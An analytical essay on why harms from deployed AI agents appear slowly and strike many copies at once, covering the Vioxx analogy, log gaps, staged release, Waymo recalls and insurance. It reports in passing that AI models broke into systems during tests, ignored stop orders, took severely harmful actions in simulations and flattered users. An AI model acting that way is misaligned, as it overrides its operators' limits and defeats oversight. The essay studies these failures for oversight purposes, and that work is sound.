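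Suppose agents' errors add 30 payment disputes a month to the 1,000 a group of companies would have had anyway. Chance alone typically moves the monthly total by about 32, the square root of 1,000, so nobody could pick out the increase in a single month. Over a year, the agents would add 360 disputes, while chance would typically move the total by about 110. Someone could notice that increase, but only by combining the companies' figures and ruling out other changes. If the companies normally had one dispute a month, 30 more would stand out immediately.

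### Vioxx

Vioxx, a painkiller that Merck sold mainly for arthritis, had both problems. More than 80 million people took it between May 1999 and September 2004 (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026, *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*). Merck then withdrew it because it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

*Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* cites an estimate that Vioxx caused up to 120,000 cardiovascular events in the United States, of which 40,000 to 60,000 were fatal. *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* gives about 100,000 heart attacks and 10,000 deaths. The two papers roughly agree on the number of events, but their death figures differ at least fourfold. Moslemzadeh and colleagues mention a possible worldwide total of 1.3 million events, calculated by applying one trial's result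 to all 80 million users. This total is probably too high, because many people took the drug only briefly, and the group's own data show a clear increase in risk only after three months of continuous use.

Doctors' reports did not settle whether Vioxx caused heart attacks, because most side effects go unreported and heart attacks are common among the kind of people who took it. In the British records that Moslemzadeh and colleagues studied, the users who had a heart attack, stroke or heart failure were 74 on average, and 42 per cent had high blood pressure. A doctor treating such a patient had little reason to suspect an arthritis pill. In February 2001 the US drug regulator, the FDA, prepared two reports on notifications of possible heart problems, but *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance* says the agency required only precautions on the label.

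A Merck trial had already produced a stronger warning. The trial compared Vioxx with naproxen, an older painkiller, in 8,076 patients, according to *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors*. Merck submitted the results to the FDA in June 2000. *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* reports that heart attacks affected 0.5 per cent of the Vioxx group and 0.1 per cent of the naproxen group. If the groups were equal in size, about 20 people had heart attacks on Vioxx and about four on naproxen.

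Nobody in the trial took a placebo, so it couldn't show whether Vioxx had caused the extra heart attacks or naproxen had prevented heart attacks in the patients who took it. The researchers suggested the second explanation. For Vioxx to have caused none of the extra heart attacks, naproxen would have had to prevent four heart attacks in five.

A later trial, which tested whether Vioxx prevented bowel polyps, did include a placebo group. Patients on Vioxx had 16 more heart attacks or strokes per 1,000 than those on placebo, with the increase appearing after 18 months of treatment. The trial could settle whether Vioxx caused the increase because patients were assigned to the drug or placebo at random, so the two groups should otherwise have had about the same number of heart attacks. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, the month the results emerged and more than five years after sales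 began.

An AI developer could run a similar trial by keeping a random group of customers on an older version of an agent and comparing their losses with other customers' losses six months later. The trial would have to last at least as long as the harm takes to appear. OpenAI's brief trial of its flattering GPT-4o update also used random groups, but it measured users' immediate reactions.

### Restrictions that lapse quietly

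Some AI product failures already have the features that make harm slow to appear. Companies that use Microsoft 365 can label emails confidential and set a policy that stops Copilot Chat, Microsoft's AI assistant, from using them in its answers. *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (Office 365 IT Pros, 2026) describes a fault that let Copilot use labelled emails in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Customers reported the fault on 21 January 2026, and Microsoft's advisory is dated 3 February.

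By 20 February a fix had reached most affected systems. But TechInformed reports that the public notices did not disclose when the fault began, how many organisations it affected or how many emails Copilot had processed. An employee who read a confidential figure in a Copilot answer might not have known that Copilot should have withheld it. If Copilot Chat counts as an agent, this was a correction failure, because the product did not follow a restriction that administrators had set. The cause was ordinary code, and nothing suggests that the model defied anyone.

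Compaction, the summarising step that Summer Yue blamed for her agent's lost instruction, can also remove a restriction without any immediate sign. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that compaction preserves what an agent can read again from disk but drops some of the rules the agent can't reread. Yet two models with very large context windows did about equally well on their tasks whether compaction happened early or late. A developer who checks only finished work could therefore miss the loss, which makes no difference until the agent has a reason to break the missing rule.

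Permissions can also outlast the situation that justified them. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) examined eight agents in commercial or public use and demonstrated on three systems that someone could exploit a user's permission after the situation had changed. According to *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with lasting memory, there is commonly no mechanism that detects when this happens. It is a correction failure only if the agent acts on a permission the user has withdrawn, rather than one the user forgot to withdraw.

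Even a successful withdrawal may come too late to prevent harm. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that cancelling an agent's credentials does not cancel a request it has already submitted or recall information it has already sent. Companies can also be slow to cancel credentials. For *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), GitGuardian retested leaked passwords and access keys that had worked in 2022, and more than 64 per cent still worked in January 2026. GitGuardian sells tools for finding such leaks, and its figure covers all kinds of software, not just agents.

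### Faults in AI-written code

A bug in code written by an agent is usually an ordinary error, not a correction failure. In one Microsoft project, GitHub Copilot added a database query that could have let an attacker insert commands, and the flaw stayed there for several weeks. If the maintainers had forbidden such queries, the same flaw would have been a correction failure and might have stayed hidden just as long. Studies of ordinary bugs therefore give some idea of how long a correction failure might stay hidden, but not of how often agents disobey.

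The Copilot example comes from *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 302,600 changes that AI assistants made to 6,299 public software projects. The study ran automatic checkers on the code before and after each change to find new problems, then looked for those problems in the latest version. Of the problems it could track, 22.7 per cent were still there. Maintainers fixed one within hours and another after 42 days, while a third, from December 2024, remained.

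The share was about the same for problems less than three months old (21.3 per cent) as for those more than nine months old (22.8 per cent). This suggests that problems that aren't fixed early tend to stay, although the older and newer ones came from different sets of changes. Most problems were also minor, since 89 per cent of those introduced concerned how easy the code was to maintain. Maintainers may also have seen some of the remaining problems and decided to leave them.

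*Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) tracked individual lines of code in 182 projects. Within 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0 per cent of the lines agents wrote and 2.7 per cent of the lines people wrote. The fixes came fastest in the first few weeks, so feedback on many bugs is quick. But this method counts a bug only once somebody fixes it, so it cannot distinguish a line with an undiscovered flaw from a sound one.

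Researchers disagree about whether agents write worse code than people. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' contributions were slightly less likely to introduce bugs, and *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) argues that the results of such comparisons can depend on the choice of measurements. Either way, harm from agents' code can appear long after the sale. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026), 170 of 1,030 attempts by agents to repair code ended in a hidden security failure, and neither tests nor review by another model was enough to reveal these failures.

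The most direct measurement of the delay comes from a single personal assistant built on OpenClaw. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 failures in this system that lasted between 13 hours and 60 days while the automatic checks showed no problem. The system had 4,286 tests, but a person reading its output discovered about 70 per cent of the failures. Most of them were ordinary faults. The list can't include undiscovered failures, so the longest delays may be missing.

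### When the model has already gone

Six months is a long time compared with how long a model stays current. Anthropic had Mythos 5 in July 2026, was testing Mythos 5.1 by September, and had moved on to Mythos 5.2 by November.

Suppose a company replaces its model every 90 days and harm takes 180 days to appear. The first harm from model A then appears on the day model C goes on sale, when customers can no longer punish the company by refusing to buy A. They can sue, or stop trusting the company altogether, but the company can reply that A is two models out of date. Customers should ignore that reply if C has the same fault, but they usually can't tell whether it does, so by leaving they might punish the company for a problem it has already solved.

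The developer may also learn less from an old failure. Before publishing its assessment, Anthropic studied the January break-in by Claude Opus 4.6 less closely than its three other cases, partly because it was discovered late and partly because the model was an early version of an older one with substantially different training. That was a reasonable use of limited time, but it shows how delay can reduce the attention a failure gets.

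Old failures are still informative when newer models share the fault. Anthropic simulated the situation in which Mythos 5 had published malicious software. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 30 per cent for its successors Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The successors took the action only after correctly stating that the situation was simulated, so they might behave differently in a real one. If model B's failure rate fell by the same proportion in the 90-day example, there would be about 1,240 failures by day 180 instead of 1,800.

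A fault in the software around a model can remain no matter how many times the model is replaced. Microsoft could have given Copilot a new model without fixing the code that let confidential emails through. Retiring a model also doesn't remove the flawed code it has written or retrieve the records it has sent.

### Searching old records

Once developers know what to look for, they can search their logs instead of waiting for all 1,800 failures to cause harm. Anthropic found the first three break-ins by its models the day after it began searching. It could search for them because it generally stores full records of such tests.

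Medical records might have exposed the risk of Vioxx in a similar way. Moslemzadeh and colleagues compared British patients' use of Vioxx in the three months before a heart attack, stroke or heart failure with their own use in earlier periods. This comparison revealed a link using records from the drug's first two years, whereas comparing the patients with other Vioxx users required three years of records. The two-year result may exaggerate the risk, because use of a new drug tends to grow, so patients would have been more likely to be taking it just before their illness than in earlier periods even if it were harmless. The researchers also knew which drug and which harm to investigate, but nobody knew that in 1999.

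To find correction failures, a developer needs a record of the agent's actions and their results, because the agent's own account may be wrong. The record also needs to include every restriction and stop order, with when the user gave it and when it reached the model. Without these entries, a forbidden deletion looks like an ordinary mistake. The developer also needs to know which model and settings the agent used, and needs records of uneventful sessions to calculate a failure rate.

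Someone must also be able to trace later harm to the session that caused it. Researchers at Georgia Tech run Vibe Security Radar, which traces published security flaws to the change that introduced them and looks for the signature of an AI tool. They attributed 35 flaws disclosed in March 2026 to AI-written code, up from six in January, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. But many signatures are missing. OpenClaw appears to be largely AI-written, yet the researchers could confirm AI involvement in only about 20 of its more than 300 security advisories, as The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure* reports.

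An incomplete log can be worse than none if people trust it. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025) describes a fault that let people reach files through Copilot without leaving an entry in the audit log. Microsoft fixed it without telling customers, so a company searching its old logs could wrongly conclude that nobody had opened a file. Wu had a similar problem during the 60-day failure. The operating system blocked the diagnostic tools, so they returned empty results, which the system recorded as normal.

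Records of who changed an agent's restrictions can also have gaps. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) found that Microsoft's tool for building agents did not log some changes to the agents' sharing and authentication settings for at least four weeks in 2025. Microsoft fixed the logging, but part of the problem later returned.

Finally, the developer must keep the logs for longer than the harm takes to appear. If it deletes them after 90 days, a search on day 180 can find only the newest 900 of the 1,800 failures. The developer could still act on those before they did damage, but the logs would no longer include the 900 that will cause harm first.

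## Failures that many copies share

All copies of an AI model share its faults because they have the same weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds. A million deployments of one model therefore provide less evidence than a million independent tests.

Effective sample size measures how much less. It is the number of independent observations that would carry as much information as a larger set of correlated ones. Let n be the number of copies and r the correlation between any two copies' outcomes. At r = 0, one copy's failure gives no information about another's, and at r = 1 the copies always fail together. The effective sample size is

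n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

*Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives how correlation between copies changes the variance of the share that fails. If each of n copies fails with probability p, independently of the others, that variance is p(1 − p)/n. If the failures of any two copies have correlation r, each pair adds a covariance of r × p(1 − p), and the variance is multiplied by 1 + (n − 1)r. The n correlated copies therefore give the same variance as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones.

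With a million copies and a correlation of only 0.01, the effective sample size is about 100:

1,000,000/(1 + 999,999 × 0.01) ≈ 100

Ten million copies would also be worth about 100, because the formula can never exceed 1/r.

The correlation between copies' failures depends on what the copies are doing. Agents that sort different inboxes meet different emails, so ordinary use tests a model in many situations and can give a good estimate of how often it fails in them. Ordinary use provides far fewer tests of anything that affects all the copies at once.

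### Two fleets with the same average

Suppose two companies each run a million agents, and each agent has a one-in-a-million chance per day of ignoring an order to stop. Both companies should expect one failure a day on average. At the first company, agents fail independently, so the chance of a day without any failure is about 37 per cent. At the second, either every agent fails or none does, so that chance is 99.9999 per cent.

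The independent fleet would have about 365 failures a year, which customers could complain about and the developer could study. The linked fleet would run for an average of 2,700 years without a failure and then have a million in one day.

The linked fleet's developer might also misread a year without failures by counting 365 million trials, one per agent per day. The rule of three would then put the daily failure rate below about one in 122 million, although the true rate is more than a hundred times higher. Because the agents are linked, the year contained 365 independent trials, which rule out only rates above 0.8 per cent a day.

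Most real products fall somewhere between these extremes, with some faults that affect one customer and others that affect thousands.

### What staged release can catch

Developers can limit shared failures by releasing a new version to a small group first, watching for problems and then expanding the release. If a product has ten million sessions a day and 1 per cent of them use the new version, a fault that occurs once in 10,000 sessions will appear about ten times a day. A fault that occurs once in a million sessions will appear about once every ten days, and the developer would need to wait 30 days for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it.

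Faults in the weights tend to recur. *MortarBench* (2026), a test of agents that process mortgage applications, asks each question twice with different sets of documents. Models that got a question wrong the first time were between 3 and 10.7 times as likely to get it wrong the second time as models that had got it right, so most errors were not random slips. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) had seven open models judge the same answers ten times each. On one set of questions, the ten judgments carried only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. Staged release will reveal a fault in the weights if ordinary users trigger it often. If only a rare situation triggers the fault, the first group of users will probably not encounter it, and full release will then put it in every copy.

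A simultaneous update can introduce a fault everywhere on the same day, as CrowdStrike's did. Staged release is most useful against this cause, because the developer can compare the updated group with everyone else. The comparison can still miss a fault if the developer measures the wrong thing, and the small group that tried OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update seemed to like it. It can also miss a fault if the group doesn't encounter the conditions that trigger it. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* reports that a recall of more than 3,000 Waymo systems covered software from the release of 20 August 2025 onwards. The cars could stop for a school bus and then drive on while its lights were still flashing, because the software could conclude that the car was in the bus's way. Cars in a trial during the school holidays would have encountered very few school buses,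 so the trial could have missed this fault.

Customers who stage their own rollouts may not know that the model has changed. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy on one set of eligibility rules rose from 89.7 per cent in March to 98.5 per cent in April, with no change of name or announcement of a new version. A change for the worse could also reach every customer unannounced.

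Copies may also share an instruction or a tool, such as OpenClaw's short list of stop phrases. A shared instruction can even make different models fail together. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had coding agents write programs from one specification for a missile-defence calculation. They then ran a million test cases on the 48 programs that passed an initial screening. Two or more programs failed on the same case 429 times, compared with about 115 times expected if they had failed independently. Many of these failures involved difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Comparing a new model's first users with everyone else would not expose such a fault, because both groups have the same instruction. The developer would also have to test changes to instructions and tools in stages, but may not control a tool that another company runs.

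Staged release protects much less against an unusual event that affects the whole fleet. On 20 December 2025, a blackout in San Francisco turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask for confirmation before proceeding. Waymo (2025) reported that its cars got through more than 7,000 dark junctions, but that a surge of these requests created a backlog and some waiting cars added to the congestion. The company told its fleet to pull over and later sent every car an update, according to Smart Cities Dive.

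The cars were waiting for help, so this was not a correction failure. But it exposed a limit on human oversight that a small trial would miss. In a blackout during a trial with 1 per cent of the cars, staff would have received only about 1 per cent of the requests and could probably have answered them. If a million agents needed human decisions in the same hour, a system that worked for 10,000 might leave most of them waiting.

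Agents can also cause one another's failures. Stanford CIS, a research centre on law and technology, points out that some of the cars stranded in San Francisco were blocking other Waymo cars, which is hard to solve if the company treats each car separately. OpenAI's agents influenced one another more actively when they exchanged messages before the Hugging Face attack. Few of these failures may appear in a small first group of agents, because the number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of agents. Ten thousand agents form about 50 million pairs, while a million form about 500 billion.

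### Whether another company's model fails differently

A buyer whose agent has failed can avoid the fault by switching to another company's model only if that model fails in different situations.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On one set of 14,042 questions with four options each, two models that both answered incorrectly chose the same wrong option about 60 per cent of the time. Random choices among the three wrong options would match 33 per cent of the time. Agreement was higher between models from the same company. It was also higher between more accurate models, even those from different companies and with different designs.

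Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. The more capable models made more similar mistakes, after allowing for the overlap that accuracy alone would produce.

Several studies report correlations that can be used directly in the formula for effective sample size. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had small models choose between a true answer and a false one. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences were related. *SynthAVE* (2026) used models to check labels for online shopping, and *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude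 and Gemini on 568 questions. The exception is *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), which found almost no relationship between Claude's errors and Gemini's on 62 questions.

| Study | Correlation within a model or family | Correlation between different models | Independent models that ten different ones would be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begin and colleagues | 0.68 | 0.40 | 2.2 |
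| *SynthAVE* | 0.53 | 0.34 | 2.5 |
| Kohli | – | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | – | 0.74 to 0.82 | 1.2 to 1.3 |
| *Response drift across frontier large language models* | – | 0.12 | 4.8 |

The forecasting figures are probably high partly because a surprising event surprises everyone. Similarly, some of the overlap in the other studies may occur because unrelated models tend to fail the same hard questions. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed data of the kind that Kim and colleagues had used and allowed for the difficulty of each question. Much of the excess correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

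But Jo and colleagues had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model has the same flaw, a question that exposes it will simply look hard. When the researchers analysed OpenAI's models alone, the correlations looked like noise, although these models probably have a lot in common. The correlations reappeared as they added other companies' models. The researchers could not determine whether the original data contained little shared error or so much that the method hid it.

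Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, also controlled for the effect of the questions by comparing each pair of models with the other 36 in their sample. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, excess agreement on wrong answers was 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar writing patterns and 0.086 for the pairs with the least similar. Choosing a sufficiently different model appears to cut this excess agreement by about half.

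A buyer has less reason than a researcher to care *why* two models fail together. Suppose each of two agents ignores 1 per cent of stop orders, and their failures on the same orders have a correlation of 0.4. The chance that both ignore a given order is

0.01² + 0.4 × 0.01 × 0.99 ≈ 0.004

If the old agent has just ignored an order, the chance that the new one would have ignored it too is about 41 per cent, compared with 1 per cent if their failures were independent. At a correlation of 0.12, the chance would be about 13 per cent.

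Switching could still help if the new agent fails less often. Failure rates differed widely between models in the shutdown tests by Biyani and colleagues, so a buyer with such results can choose a more obedient model. The studies of shared errors measured wrong answers, not ignored orders, so the correlation for correction failures could be higher or lower. But an agent from a different company may still have the same faults.

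A buyer could also keep both suppliers and use one model to check the other. Ron and colleagues found that majority votes among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million cases, even though the programs shared faults. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a less encouraging study by Nogueira and colleagues, in which a vote among five programs written by different models achieved less than half the improvement that independent failures would have allowed.

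### Insurance as a price signal

Insurance premiums could help buyers learn about risks they have not experienced. An insurer sees claims from many companies and can charge more to cover agents that cause more losses. Buyers can then compare premiums, and developers have a reason to make their agents safer. This works well when losses are roughly independent.

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1 per cent chance per year of losing $1 million because of an agent. It should expect $10 million in claims a year. If the losses are independent, there will usually be between 4 and 16 claims, and $20 million will almost always be enough to pay them. If the losses all come from one shared fault, the insurer will on average pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the remaining year. The expected loss is the same, but the insurer needs fifty times as much money available.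 It also has a 90 per cent chance of receiving no claims in its first ten years, so its records will help little in setting premiums.

Insurers are worried about these shared failures. Kevin Kalinich, head of cyber at the insurance broker Aon, said the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company's agent. According to Tom's Hardware, he said it could not absorb a failure further up the supply chain that caused a thousand losses at once. Chubb, a large insurer, warns in a guide for risk managers that AI errors "replicate across transactions" and that losses may become more correlated.

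Several insurers have responded by trying to exclude AI risks from their policies. The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies* summarises a Financial Times report from late 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to do so. Aicentral's *The coverage gap* reports that WR Berkley's proposed exclusion applied to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, and that AIG said it had no immediate plans to use its exclusions. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy language for much of the American industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. InsuranceNewsNet's *Who's left holding the risk when insurers drop AI liability coverage?* cites industry estimates that a large majority of new commercial forms include this language.

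A buyer can infer from an exclusion that an insurer does not want a risk, but not how large the risk is. If covering agent A costs $10,000 a year and covering agent B for the same work costs $30,000, the buyer has reason to suspect that B is more dangerous. If the policy excludes all AI, the buyer can't compare A and B this way, and B's developer can't get it cheaper coverage by making it safer. The insurer may not even expect large losses. InsuranceNewsNet attributes the exclusions to the lack of any loss history from which to calculate a price.

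An exclusion could still put pressure on developers, because a company that knows it must pay for its own losses has more reason to choose an agent carefully. But Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, reports that most clients have not checked for exclusions. Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, interviewed Erin Kenneally, who says insurers are removing AI from policies faster than they are adding it. Kenneally has a commercial interest in the problem, since her company aims to give insurers the evidence they need to price AI risks, but the law firm Fenwick also warns that cover may shrink through revised definitions and standard forms instead of one conspicuous exclusion.

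Munich Re, Armilla and others sell separate AI liability policies, with limits of $2 million to $50 million and premiums from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand dollars a year, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026) reports that Armilla tests a model for weaknesses before insuring it and refuses some uses, such as medical diagnosis. These policies are the closest thing to the price signal the market argument needs, because a developer whose agent fails Armilla's test could lose sales to insured rivals.

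Ordinary cyber insurance may not cover losses from an agent that ignores a stop order. Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* explains that most such policies require a security event, such as a break-in. An agent that uses access its owner gave it may cause a loss without such an event.

Even when insurers cover AI agents, premiums may not reflect failures that many copies share. Tom's Hardware reports that Chubb agreed to cover some AI incidents but excluded events that could cause "widespread" incidents at the same time. A premium on those terms reflects only isolated failures, so an agent that rarely fails alone could be cheap to insure even if one bad update could make every copy fail.

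*The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the security policy think tank CSIS, proposes that the American government prepare to cover catastrophic, correlated AI losses that private insurers cannot, much as the Price-Anderson Act does for nuclear accidents. It also calls for independent organisations to verify the safety of AI systems, which would give insurers better information. If the government provided the cover without charging riskier developers more, victims would receive compensation, but prices would still not reflect how dangerous an agent is.

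### When a shared fault is easier to repair

Mild, frequent faults are easier to fix when they share a cause, because engineers can learn from any one case and repair every copy with one update. If each copy had a different fault, engineers would have to find and repair each one separately.

Waymo has made such a repair quickly. On 20 April 2026, one of its empty cars drove into a flooded section of road. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* reports that all 3,791 cars in the recall had the same fault and had received an interim update by the end of that day. Because the cars shared their software, one incident in an empty car led to an update for the whole fleet, whereas a human driver who makes the same mistake teaches other drivers very little.

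A fault closer to a correction failure took much longer to repair. On 8 May 2026, a Waymo car stopped when a police officer signalled it to, then lost sight of the officer, drove forward and hit another vehicle. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* says Waymo began sending out a fix in mid-September. Waymo finished on 6 November, six months after the crash, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

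A repair sent to every copy can fail in all of them. In November 2025, Waymo updated its fleet to stop its cars from passing school buses. A year later, regulators were investigating whether the update had worked, because most of the violations had happened after Waymo said the fix was in place.
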